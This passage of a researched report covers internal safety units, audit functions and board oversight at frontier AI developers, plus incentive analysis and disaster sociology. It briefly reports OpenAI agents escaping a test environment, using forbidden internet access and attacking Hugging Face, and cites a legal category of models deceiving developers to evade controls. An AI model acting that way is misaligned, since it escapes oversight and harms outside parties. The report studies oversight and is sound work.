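# Internal safety units at AI developers and whether they surface hazards

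## What internal safety units are and what it means to surface a hazard

Internal safety units are teams, committees or functions inside an advanced AI developer whose job is to find, assess or check safety risks in the company's own products. Much of what they find is easy to fix and nobody minds hearing about it, but some findings are more awkward. Suppose a tester learns three weeks before a planned release that the new model will guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure if the novice splits the request into harmless-looking parts. Fixing this would take two months. If the company releases the model anyway and someone gets hurt, the tester's notes become evidence in a lawsuit. The question is whether such findings reach people who can act on them, and whether outsiders at risk ever hear of them.

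### Hazard, risk and unwelcome findings

Safety engineers define a hazard as a potential source of harm, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on structured safety arguments, applies that definition to frontier AI. In the invented case, the model's willingness to answer split-up questions is a hazard from the day training produces it, even if nobody has noticed it or been harmed by it.

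*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares two established definitions of risk. ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management, defines risk as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. Under the general definition, the tester's finding is itself a source of risk because it threatens the release date, and publishing it threatens more than that. A risk department could sincerely apply that definition and conclude that the tester's memo is the risk it needs to manage.

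Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, observed that risk management teams at big technology companies dealt mostly with business risks such as litigation and reputational damage, and that societal risks from AI were usually not a major concern. Ziosi and colleagues prioritize the safety definition because frontier AI can endanger lives. It is also the definition that fits a question about hazards.

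An unwelcome finding is one whose disclosure would lose the company money or time, hurt its reputation or expose it to legal risk. This depends on the harm to the company rather than the severity of the hazard, so a company may welcome a finding about a grave hazard with a one-line fix but not one about a modest hazard in its flagship product.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law reproduced in the AGORA legislation database as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines the term more exactly as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year, counting its affiliates. Fixed thresholds go out of date quickly in this field, and the California Department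 of Technology's page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists the definitions the department must reassess by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

### The units and the three lines model

Seven kinds of unit are common at AI developers, though few companies have all of them. Knowing whom a unit answers to helps show what it can do with an unwelcome finding. The usual tool for working this out is the three lines model, a way of dividing risk work that became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Schuett cites a 2015 survey in which 75% of 14,518 internal audit professionals, from 166 countries, said their organisation followed the model.

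In *The IIA's Three Lines Model* (2020), the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, divides the work by role. People in the first line make and deliver the product, and they own the risks it creates. At an AI developer these are the researchers who train the model and the managers who ship it. People in the second line bring expertise on risk: they support the first line, monitor it and challenge it. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether all this risk management works and reports to the board. The board oversees everyone. Applied to AI developers, the model gives roughly this picture:

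| Unit | What it does | Place in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Studies how models go wrong and builds safeguards | First line when it builds safeguards, second when it criticises them |
| Capability testing | Measures whether a model can do dangerous things, such as breaking into networks | Second line |
| Security and incident response | Guards the model against theft and deals with misuse and accidents | First line when it runs defences, second when it advises |
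| Advisory committee | Reviews test results and recommends whether to release | Second line, unless it is independent of management |
| Internal audit | Checks whether the company's risk management works | Third line |
| Board committee | Oversees management | Part of the board, above the lines |
| Reporting hotline | Carries a worry past an employee's own manager | A channel between the lines and the top |

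Several of the placements are split between lines, which the IIA expects because its lines are roles, and one team or even one person can hold two of them. Norman Marks, a writer on corporate risk, thinks the overlap is serious enough to undermine the model. The IIA revised the model on 8 July 2026, and the second line is now defined by "specialized expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge." *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, by Marks, points out that an information security department provides all of these while also designing and operating controls, which is first-line work. Marks argues that, under this wording, a great many departments belong in both lines. The problem is more acute in safety research at an AI developer, because the researcher who built the filter against dangerous laboratory questions is often both the person best able to test it and the one with most to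 lose if it fails.

The IIA regards second-line staff as "never fully independent from management", even where they report directly to the board, because their work feeds into management's decisions. *The Three Lines Intertwined*, an article in the IIA's magazine *Internal Auditor*, describes second-line testing groups whose methods, documentation and reports have matured so much that the groups often resemble audit functions. They resemble them only in method, since their managers can still reassign them. If the table is about right, most of the people an AI developer employs to find dangers answer indirectly to the people whose plans an unwelcome finding would upset.

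Internal audit is the exception, but the term has two meanings. Schuett (2023) explains in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that people outside corporate governance use it for any audit a company carries out on itself. In the technical sense, it means a standing function that evaluates risk management and reports to the board. For this kind of internal audit, the IIA requires the board to hire and fire the chief auditor, meet with that person without management present, and ensure that auditors have access to the people and data they need. The auditors also do not vouch for anything they recently ran themselves. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) applies this last condition to AI developers. Auditors there need to be separate from the safety teams as well as the product teams, because an engineer who moves from safety into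 audit may end up checking controls they designed. A developer's announced "internal audit" of its model may be useful without meeting any of these conditions.

The EU has included a similar division in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance, meaning an evidence-backed statement that the controls work. Oversight falls to the board or a similar body, and the other three responsibilities correspond closely to the three lines. The Code also recommends that the executive in charge of support and monitoring not run research or product development, which goes a little beyond the IIA's model.

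Nobody really knows how much protection these arrangements give. Schuett's 2022 article found no high-quality studies, in any industry, of whether the three lines model reduces risk. It also reported criticisms from banking that second-line staff work close to the profit-makers and come to share their view of risk, or lack the skill to challenge them, and that when several groups are in charge, each may assume another is handling the problem. AI developers had a further difficulty of their own, since their technical safety, ethics and policy teams could do second-line work but rarely saw themselves as responsible for risk management. The model is useful for showing who answers to whom, but having every role filled is not evidence that hazards come to light.

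### The path of a hazard through the company

Surfacing a hazard means reporting it to people who can act on it, first inside the company and then, if outsiders are at risk, outside it. This takes a series of steps, and different people usually control different steps.

1. Someone has to look for the hazard. In the invented case, a tester needs the time and the permission to try split-up questions.
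2. Someone has to recognise it. The tester sees a string of innocent answers and has to realise that together they make a dangerous procedure.
3. Someone has to escalate it, that is, pass it to a person with more authority. The tester writes to the head of testing, who tells the executive responsible for the release.
4. Someone with authority has to act, for instance by delaying the release or restricting the model.
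5. Where outsiders are at risk, the company has to disclose it to them or to a regulator.

Textbook risk management uses different stages from the chain above. Ziosi and colleagues list planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, and leave out communication and reporting to keep their survey manageable. Their stages describe what a company should do with a risk once it knows about one. The chain above follows a finding from person to person, because an unwelcome finding can stall at each handover even when the analysis is excellent.

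A small calculation, purely illustrative, gives a feel for how losses add up. Let the first four steps succeed with probabilities 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, each given that the step before it succeeded. The share of hazards that get all the way to action is then

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.24.

About three hazards in four never lead to action, even though no single step has a very low chance of success. If the company spent heavily on testing until it looked for every hazard, the first probability would rise to 1.0, but the product would rise only to about 0.29. If it instead made sure that management acted on every hazard that reached it, raising the 0.6 to 1.0, the product would be about 0.39. Perfecting a step that succeeds with probability *p* multiplies the product by 1/*p*, so perfecting the weakest step raises it most. Disclosure would be a fifth factor. If the company disclosed half of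 the hazards it had acted on, outsiders would hear of about 12% of all hazards.

In real companies, changing one step can change the others, which the calculation ignores. Testers who watch management shelve three reports in a row may not write a fourth, and may stop looking where awkward findings tend to be. A weak fourth step can therefore weaken the first three. An improvement in an early step can also weaken a later one, as when a flood of new test results leaves the person who reads them less time for each. The calculation also counts all hazards equally, so a unit could raise its percentage by looking for trivial hazards and ignoring the worst.

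### What outsiders can and cannot count

Measured numbers would be better than the invented ones, but they are hard to get because outsiders see only the hazards that a company published, that somebody leaked, or that ended in an accident. They do not see the hazards that a unit found and the company quietly fixed, or the ones that management kept hidden.

A count of publicly known hazards measures neither the success nor the failure of a developer's safety units. Suppose two developers each have 100 hazards. At the careful one, the safety units surface 90, and the company fixes them all and publishes five. One of the ten they missed causes an accident. At the careless one, the units surface only 20. Management fixes five and hides 15, two of which leak, and four of the 80 hazards that nobody found cause accidents. An outsider counts six known hazards at each company. The mix carries some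 information, since five voluntary publications look better than two leaks, but a company can improve its mix by publishing its least damaging findings. To calculate a success rate, an outsider would need to know how many hazards there were to begin with, perhaps by planting known faults and counting how many the units surface.

Official reporting only partly fills the gap. Under SB 53, frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, but these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The public will get only an anonymised, aggregated annual summary, with the first due from January 2027. The definition of an incident is also narrow. Three of the four kinds require that harm has already happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test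 built to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The invented tester's finding fits none of them. Most hazards that a safety unit catches in time will go uncounted, even though these are the cases that would show the unit is working.

The companies' own documents have a different weakness, since the commitments in them may not reflect practice. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers. These frameworks are published policies on which capabilities a developer tests for and which safeguards those capabilities trigger. Seven of the twelve scored 0% on involving internal audit, and most scored near zero on commitments to look for risks not already on a list. The scores cover only what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less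 than it promises.

### Concealment and blindness

A hazard can fail to surface through concealment, where management knew about it and kept it from people who needed to know, or through blindness, where nobody with authority understood it. Outsiders can't tell the two apart, at least at first. After an accident, the public tends to assume concealment, while the company claims blindness.

Concealment of a hazard and failure to notice one need different remedies. Hiring more testers does nothing about a report that an executive is withholding. That problem calls for duties to disclose, penalties, and ways to get around the people concealing the hazard. If no one has noticed the hazard, whistleblower protection won't help, and the developer needs search, skill and better connections between departments.

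A safety unit can miss a hazard even when no one acts in bad faith. One criticism in Schuett's 2022 article is that second-line staff may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Evidence of a hazard can also be spread across departments, so that no one has enough of it to be alarmed. The IIA's *Tone at the Top* (2026), a newsletter for boards, warns that company-wide risks become harder to detect when information stays within separate functions. It cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals in which only 9% reported a mature effort to join up the work of those functions.

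California's SB 53 draws a similar line between concealing a hazard and failing to surface it. The law forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who conceals a finding with a false statement breaks the law, but one who makes the same statement because the finding never reached them may well not.

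In an intermediate case, managers deliberately avoid learning about a hazard. They might cancel a test because they can guess the result, or hint that they would rather not have certain things in writing. The word "reasonable" gives a court some discretion in such cases. Another part of the law requires large developers to give staff who work on the risk of critical incidents a way to report catastrophic dangers anonymously inside the company. Developers must share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any officer or director accused in a report. A director who has received such a report can still misjudge it, but would find it hard to claim not to have been told.

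## How developers set up these units and what they may examine

At OpenAI, a safety group makes recommendations and management decides whether to follow them. At Anthropic, a safety officer and the chief executive make the decision together, and the board usually hears about it afterwards. Both companies' published policies are detailed enough to trace where an unwelcome finding would go, but they are much vaguer about who checks that the process works.

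### OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of company leaders from several departments. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025), the company's main safety framework, the group recommends what safeguards a new model needs, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee, formed in May 2024, oversees those decisions. It can also delay a major release over unresolved safety concerns, according to an update on OpenAI's voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025).

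The tester who found the dangerous laboratory procedure would therefore have to convince the Safety Advisory Group, which would have to convince the executives who want to release the model. If the executives refused, the board committee could still hold back the release, but only if it had heard about the problem.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations in California and the EU. Before releasing a model, OpenAI has to write down why it considers the risks acceptable and what might make that reasoning fail. The legal department decides which updates the framework needs and runs the process for making them. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for the company's compliance with the EU Code of Practice. Having lawyers maintain a compliance document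 doesn't imply bad intent, but lawyers are trained to protect the company and may lean towards the general definition of risk, which includes the risk posed by a damaging memo.

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the company said it was streamlining before a stock market listing. OpenAI then denied that it had disbanded the team. It said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Nobody disputes that senior staff now divide the work by subject, so the disagreement is mostly about whether to call them a team.

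The division matters most for hazards that involve more than one subject. Weeks before the reported change, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident involved both hacking skill and a loss of control. Constantin concludes that "no single team now holds the whole picture". This may overstate the problem a little, since Jain hears from all the subject leaders and the Safety Advisory Group draws on several departments. Still, someone who reads three separate summaries is probably less likely to notice a connection than people who work on all three subjects together.

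OpenAI had broken up safety teams before. In May 2024 it dissolved its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, and said it was integrating the work into its other research. That October it disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on preparing for highly capable AI, and moved its members to other groups.

Axios reported on 18 August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). The company had just determined that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability.

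### Anthropic

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July 2026 centres on a Risk Report that the company publishes every three to six months. Staff experts assess the dangers of Anthropic's models and draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee responsible for carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. Afterwards they send the report, their decisions and the colleagues' feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the directors.

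Sending directors the feedback is a good idea because the finished report gives only management's conclusions, and directors who also read the objections can find out that the tester disagreed. The policy also promises unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, so a manager who left out an awkward result would have to hide the omission from many informed readers.

The board usually learns all this too late to prevent the decision. It and the Trust must approve going ahead only if the case for doing so relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the reports let Anthropic signal that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high even if it decides to proceed. Since April 2026, the Trust can also request an outside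 review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's list of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026).

The Responsible Scaling Officer has far more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The officer approves relevant development and release decisions, and could withhold approval from a model they thought unsafe. The officer also reviews major contracts, oversees whether the policy has enough resources, receives reports of violations and interprets the policy. But someone who has approved a release has a stake in its having been safe, so they would be a poor choice to investigate it later.

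| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Subject leaders under the head of safety; the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations | Staff experts, with feedback from colleagues |
| Who decides | Company leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| What the board sees | Its committee oversees leadership's decisions, major releases and material changes to the governance framework | Risk Reports, decisions and internal feedback, normally after approval |
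| When the board can intervene | Its committee can delay a release | Its approval is necessary when marginal risk is central to the argument |
| Internal audit function for safety | None named in the governance framework | None among the governance commitments |

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

A safety framework also affects what a unit looks for, because a team can more easily get time and money for a risk that the company has promised to test for. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the published policies of twelve developers. The table summarizes the policies of four of these developers as of December 2025.

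| Developer | Risks the policy covers | Conditions for halting release | Conditions for halting development | Timing of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Hacking; chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; advanced autonomy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
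| xAI | Malicious use; loss of control | Yes | No | No |

Misalignment here means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. A tester at Google DeepMind who suspected misalignment could point to a category in the company's own policy. Meta's earlier policy did not list misalignment, so a tester there would have been raising an unlisted risk. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers promise very little effort on such risks. Meta has since published a new policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose second version appeared in 2026.

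All twelve policies include something on accountability, but this doesn't show who can stop a release at these four companies. METR counts an intention to set up internal or outside oversight as accountability, and a developer can intend that while leaving the final decision with the executives who want to ship the model.

### Who checks the checkers

Commitment 8 of the EU Code of Practice divides responsibility for risk among the board, management and others. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, by Gomez and colleagues, the commitment requires a company that signs the Code to decide, and record in writing, who assesses its processes for identifying, prioritising, reducing and monitoring large-scale risks. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body. The company may choose employees or outsiders as assessors, so the Code requires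 assurance without requiring an internal audit department.

OpenAI gives the oversight role in the EU to the board of OpenAI Ireland. To check that staff follow the rules, it relies on "ongoing legal and compliance reviews". These reviews are not internal audit in the technical sense, because legal and compliance staff work for management and so normally belong to the second line. Outsiders do audit the company's information security, but those audits examine whether someone could steal the model, not whether the model is dangerous.

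Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it implements its policy. It also commissions an outside review about once a year, which it limits to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The outside reviewer could check whether a Risk Report came out on time and went to the right people, but not whether its conclusion was correct.

In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and published four shortcomings. Staff had finished one round of tests three days late, and the company lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. A more serious shortcoming was that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Leaving these out can make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic may well have been right that all four lapses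 posed minimal risk, but it was judging its own mistakes.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic discloses an internal audit function for safety. Internal audit is standard at publicly traded companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft, so they don't need to create an internal audit function, but their auditors have to examine dangerous models as well as accounts and computer systems. An internal audit department works from a plan that the board approves, usually for the coming year, and a risk missing from the plan may go unexamined for a long time.

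### What an auditor could examine

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* divides what an audit can examine into three layers. A model-level audit examines the model and the tests run on it. In the laboratory example, auditors would try the split-up questions themselves and ask whether the company's tests could have caught them. A system-level audit examines the safeguards around the model, such as monitoring, access controls and incident response. Here auditors would check whether anyone would notice a user assembling the procedure piece by piece. A governance-level audit examines decisions. The auditors would trace the tester's memo to find out who read it and who had the authority to delay the release.

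Each kind of audit can be misleading by itself. Model-level audits provide the most direct evidence of danger, but they are expensive, slow down releases and go out of date as people discover new ways around safeguards. System-level auditors can confirm that a company would detect an attack without learning how often attacks succeed. Governance-level audits are the cheapest and stay valid longest, but a company with excellent paperwork can still be unsafe. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had documented its risks and its incident procedures, but it left known weaknesses unpatched, and attackers used them in a huge data breach in 2017.

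What auditors can conclude also depends on the information they get. Gomez and colleagues adopt four grades of it:

| Information | Examples | What auditors lose without it | Security risk of sharing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, policies, board minutes | A sound audit plan and any serious audit of governance | Low |
| Procedural | Internal procedures, test methods, system documentation | The ability to judge whether controls are well designed | Moderate |
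| Operational | Interviews, incident records, walk-throughs of how staff work | Evidence that people follow the procedures | Medium to high |
| Technical | Model weights, logs, test results, code | Direct evidence about the model and its safeguards | Highest |

The step from procedural to operational information is probably the most important for surfacing hazards. Before that step, auditors read only about how the company is supposed to work. At Boeing, audits of actual practice on the 737 MAX found systematic failures to follow documented procedures. An auditor would also use interviews and incident records to find the tester's memo, or to learn from the tester why there wasn't one.

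*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* describes three cases in which AI developers have already let outsiders see some of this material. METR assessed OpenAI's method for testing gpt-oss-120b, an openly released model, from documentation of the procedure alone. For a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR also had interviews, written answers and a checklist of assumptions, which let it rate where the evidence was strong or weak. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, went further and read the private reasoning of two OpenAI models, under limits on how much it could read and for how long. Similar limits would work for employees. If auditors still can't see what they need, professional standards require them to offer only "limited" assurance and explain why.

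Developers also face a trade-off in choosing auditors. Employees know the company and can work inside its security perimeter, but outsiders may doubt their independence. A hired firm looks more independent, but it knows less about the systems and would have to take sensitive material outside the company. The paper suggests that a mixture offers the best balance, with a chief auditor on staff who brings in specialists and decides what each of them sees. A developer could also start with a hired firm and build its own department later, as the British bank Monzo roughly did between 2018 and 2024.

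Timing is harder to settle because companies usually audit their riskiest areas once a year, while major AI models come out about every 110 days, by the estimate that Gomez and colleagues cite. A developer on that schedule would release three models between annual audits. Annual audits make sense for decision-making structures, which change slowly. For models, Gomez and colleagues suggest extra audits after an incident or a jump in ability, quick reviews that take six to eight weeks, and continuous automatic checks. More frequent audits take time from the people who run the safety tests, so a developer can't simply audit everything every quarter.

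AI developers have concentrated on the first layer and on security. Gomez and colleagues found in December 2025 that outside testers examined particular abilities and safeguards, while certification firms examined information security. The researchers saw little evidence that anyone provided assurance about governance, organisational controls or whether developers followed their own safety frameworks. Anthropic's yearly procedural review covers part of that gap, but it might miss a reckless management decision if everyone followed the procedure.

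### Models used only inside the company

A model can cause harm before its public release, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Developers also use their models to help build the next ones, so a hidden fault in one model could spread to its successors. Customers and independent researchers find many faults in public models, but they would have no chance to spot a fault in a model used only inside the company.

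The company documents cover internal models only in part. OpenAI applies the risk processes in its governance framework to internal models "in some cases", to address the risk that a model gets around oversight. An employee who misused an unreleased model to plan a cyberattack would seem to fall outside that wording, although other OpenAI policies may apply. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover an internal model if the company has determined that it could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model that does large-scale research with full autonomy. Anthropic also promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses such risks, so a model that it has not yet assessed can stay in use without the 30-day period starting.

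Developers disagreed widely in 2025 about how much testing internal use requires. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from advanced technology, one company reported no formal risk management requirements before broad internal use, while another required the same effort as for a public release. OpenAI answered that it would apply extra safeguards during development to models that had reached, or were forecast to reach, "Critical", the highest level in its framework. It had no such models at the time. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking.

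OpenAI has given internal use more attention since the summer. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set out plans to secure the company's research environments and expand its monitoring of models' reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, treats internal deployment as a separate stage, with alignment tests and close monitoring. This extends scrutiny to the system level, but the board can't learn from monitoring the models whether managers act on the findings.

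California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, but it is still unclear whether the EU's AI Act applies to models that a company never releases, as Pistillo explains. The Act exempts AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development, and it excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market. A developer might argue that a model used only to improve other models fits the first exemption.

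### Why a company may prefer not to look

Some of these gaps exist because the field is young and the work is difficult. Others may persist because looking for problems can hurt a company. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) describes this disincentive in environmental regulation. Companies often have to inspect themselves to comply with pollution rules. Occidental Petroleum, for example, had to monitor 140,000 possible leak points at its Texas facilities. But inspections also create evidence that can be used against the company. An angry employee may take the results to the regulator, a court may compel loyal employees to testify about them, and opponents in a lawsuit may obtain the files. Finding a problem can therefore make a company more likely to be held liable for it than if it had never checked, or the company may at least believe so.

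An invented case shows how this can lead a company to stay ignorant. Suppose a developer suspects that one of its models has a hazard for which it could face a $100 million penalty. If it doesn't investigate, there is a 10% chance that the authorities find out and impose the penalty. An investigation would raise this to 40%, because of the documents and witnesses it creates. The extra expected liability is

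(0.40 − 0.10) × $100 million = $30 million.

Investigating would also let the company fix the hazard, which would bring it $20 million through better sales and fewer accidents. On average, the company would still lose $10 million by investigating, so it won't investigate if it cares only about money. More generally, such a company investigates only if the gain from the fix exceeds the rise in the probability of a penalty multiplied by the size of the penalty. Harm to outsiders, even thousands of them, doesn't affect the decision unless the company has to pay for it.

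Regulators and companies can change the numbers in several ways. Each row below changes one thing and leaves the rest of the example alone.

| Change | Extra expected liability from looking | Net result of looking |
|---|---|---|
| None | $30 million | −$10 million |
| Halve the penalty for companies that investigate and disclose | $10 million | +$10 million |
| Keep audit papers out of court, so that looking raises the chance of a penalty only to 25% | $15 million | +$5 million |
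| Improve outside detection, so that the chance without looking is 25% | $15 million | +$5 million |
| Fine companies $15 million for failing to look | $15 million | +$5 million |
| Double the penalty to $200 million | $60 million | −$40 million |

In the last row, doubling the penalty adds $30 million to the company's incentive not to investigate. A larger penalty can still encourage companies to prevent hazards they already understand, but it discourages them from looking for unknown hazards when the search makes a penalty much more likely.

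The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a version of the first remedy in 1995. As Pfaff and Sanchirico explain, it waives the part of a fine that reflects the seriousness of a violation if the company found the problem through systematic audits, disclosed it within 21 days, fixed it within 60 and met several other conditions. Companies that found the problem some other way get 75% off that part. Companies still have to pay back whatever they gained by breaking the rules. Neither reduction applies to violations that have caused or may cause serious harm. That exclusion is understandable, but it leaves companies without help for the discoveries they have most reason to fear. If AI regulators copied the policy, a hazard serious enough to worry about would probably not qualify.

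Several American states went further and kept the papers from environmental self-audits out of court, and some added immunity for companies that reported violations voluntarily. Critics object that this weakens the incentive to prevent and fix violations. Similar protection for AI developers could also keep audit papers from people their models have injured. Pfaff and Sanchirico had earlier proposed a narrower solution, in which the regulator reduces a fine to the extent that it relied on the company's own audit to detect the problem. This avoids punishing the company for having looked while keeping the rest of the penalty.

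Better outside detection makes it riskier for a developer to stay ignorant of hazards. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. If these organisations would probably find a hazard anyway, OpenAI gains less by not looking for it.

Discovering a hazard may hurt an AI developer more by delaying a release than by bringing a fine. A test result that puts a model over a danger threshold can oblige the company to build new safeguards before it sells the model, which gives managers a reason to prefer an inconclusive test. Developers can remove much of that temptation by treating a model as over the threshold whenever they can't rule it out. OpenAI reports having done this even without direct evidence that a model had crossed the threshold. Under such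 a rule, skipping a test no longer avoids the safeguards, and a company that believes its model is safe has to test it to show that. However, the rule only works for dangers that already have a threshold, and it still depends on someone admitting that they are in doubt.

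## How warning signs are recognised and passed upward

A company can look for hazards and still not understand what it finds. In late May 2026, OpenAI staff saw an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) using an improvised message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. The company took almost eight more weeks to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Sociologists have been explaining delays like this since the 1970s, and most of their explanations don't involve concealment.

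### Warnings that build up unnoticed

The idea that disasters build up quietly over a long time comes from the British sociologist Turner. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), he compared the public inquiries into three disasters and found that all three had been developing for years.

Turner called this phase the incubation period. Before it, an organisation has settled beliefs about what is dangerous and takes matching precautions. During it, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, and people either don't notice them or misread them. Then an incident exposes the gap in the defences and the disaster follows. After the rescue work, an inquiry helps the organisation update its beliefs, and its recommendations present a messy problem as a tidy one, which makes it look far more obvious than it did at the time.

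*Barry Turner*, a review of the sociologist's work, lists Turner's four reasons why people miss the events of the incubation period. They hold rigid beliefs, dismiss complaints from outsiders, or concentrate on a "decoy", a conspicuous problem that hides a bigger one. The information they need is scattered or buried in noise. Rules fall out of date, so people break them without anyone noticing. People are also reluctant to fear the worst, so they play down a danger even as it emerges.

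All four could affect the tester who found the dangerous laboratory procedure. Colleagues may believe that dangerous requests come as single questions, and they may be busy that week with a showy but harmless trick that makes the model swear. The logs of users splitting up their questions may belong to another department. The testing rules may have been written for an older model that couldn't have answered the questions. If the tester does raise the matter, the easiest reply is that no novice would have the patience.

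Turner thought some neglect is unavoidable because organisations coordinate partly by getting their decision-makers to ignore the same things. Powerful groups can influence what those decision-makers ignore by deciding what officially counts as a hazard, so a blind spot may benefit someone even if nobody planned it.

Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, pointed out a gap in this evidence. Accident investigations examine systems that failed and leave out similar systems that didn't. If ignored warnings are just as common at companies where nothing goes wrong, they don't predict disasters. Turner also cautioned against judging decision-makers too harshly with hindsight. The theory is more useful for deciding where a company should look than for estimating how likely it is to have a disaster.

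### How NASA got used to damage

People can also know about a danger and stop seeing it as one. In January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch, killing its crew of seven, because the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of its booster rockets, had failed. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that nobody had broken the rules or gambled with lives they understood to be at risk, according to a summary by Psych Safety. She rejected the usual explanation that managers under pressure to launch had knowingly overruled their engineers.

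Engineers had been finding damage to the shuttles' O-rings for years. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they tried fixes such as a heat-resistant putty, and because the shuttles kept coming back, NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In each round, NASA noticed a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence and officially accepted the risk, and then the shuttle flew. The next review compared any new damage with what the last one had accepted, rather than with the original standard.

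Small steps can move a standard a long way. Suppose, purely for illustration, that engineers accept damage up to 20% worse than the worst they have accepted before. After ten rounds, the limit has grown by a factor of

1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2,

although no single decision raised it by more than a fifth. A review that always printed the original limit beside the current one would at least make the drift visible.

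The signs were easy to misread. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that some were mixed. A clean flight would follow a damaged one, and engineers would conclude that they had fixed the problem. Others were weak because, although the damage was unusually bad, the circumstances were so odd that a repeat seemed unlikely. Still others became routine, with damage appearing so often that it seemed to confirm that the machine was working as predicted.

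Vaughan argues that NASA's reviewers didn't step in because of structural secrecy, in which nobody hides bad news from the boss but it arrives in a form that no longer sounds bad. Everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring damage. But the four-level review before each launch depended on analysis from the project teams, which had already judged the damage safe, and each level built on that judgement. Safety staff heard about a problem only if engineers had classed it as serious.

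NASA's review was open to all and deliberately adversarial. An AI developer with a tough advisory committee could therefore have the same problem if the committee relies on summaries written by people who have already decided that a finding is minor.

### Columbia

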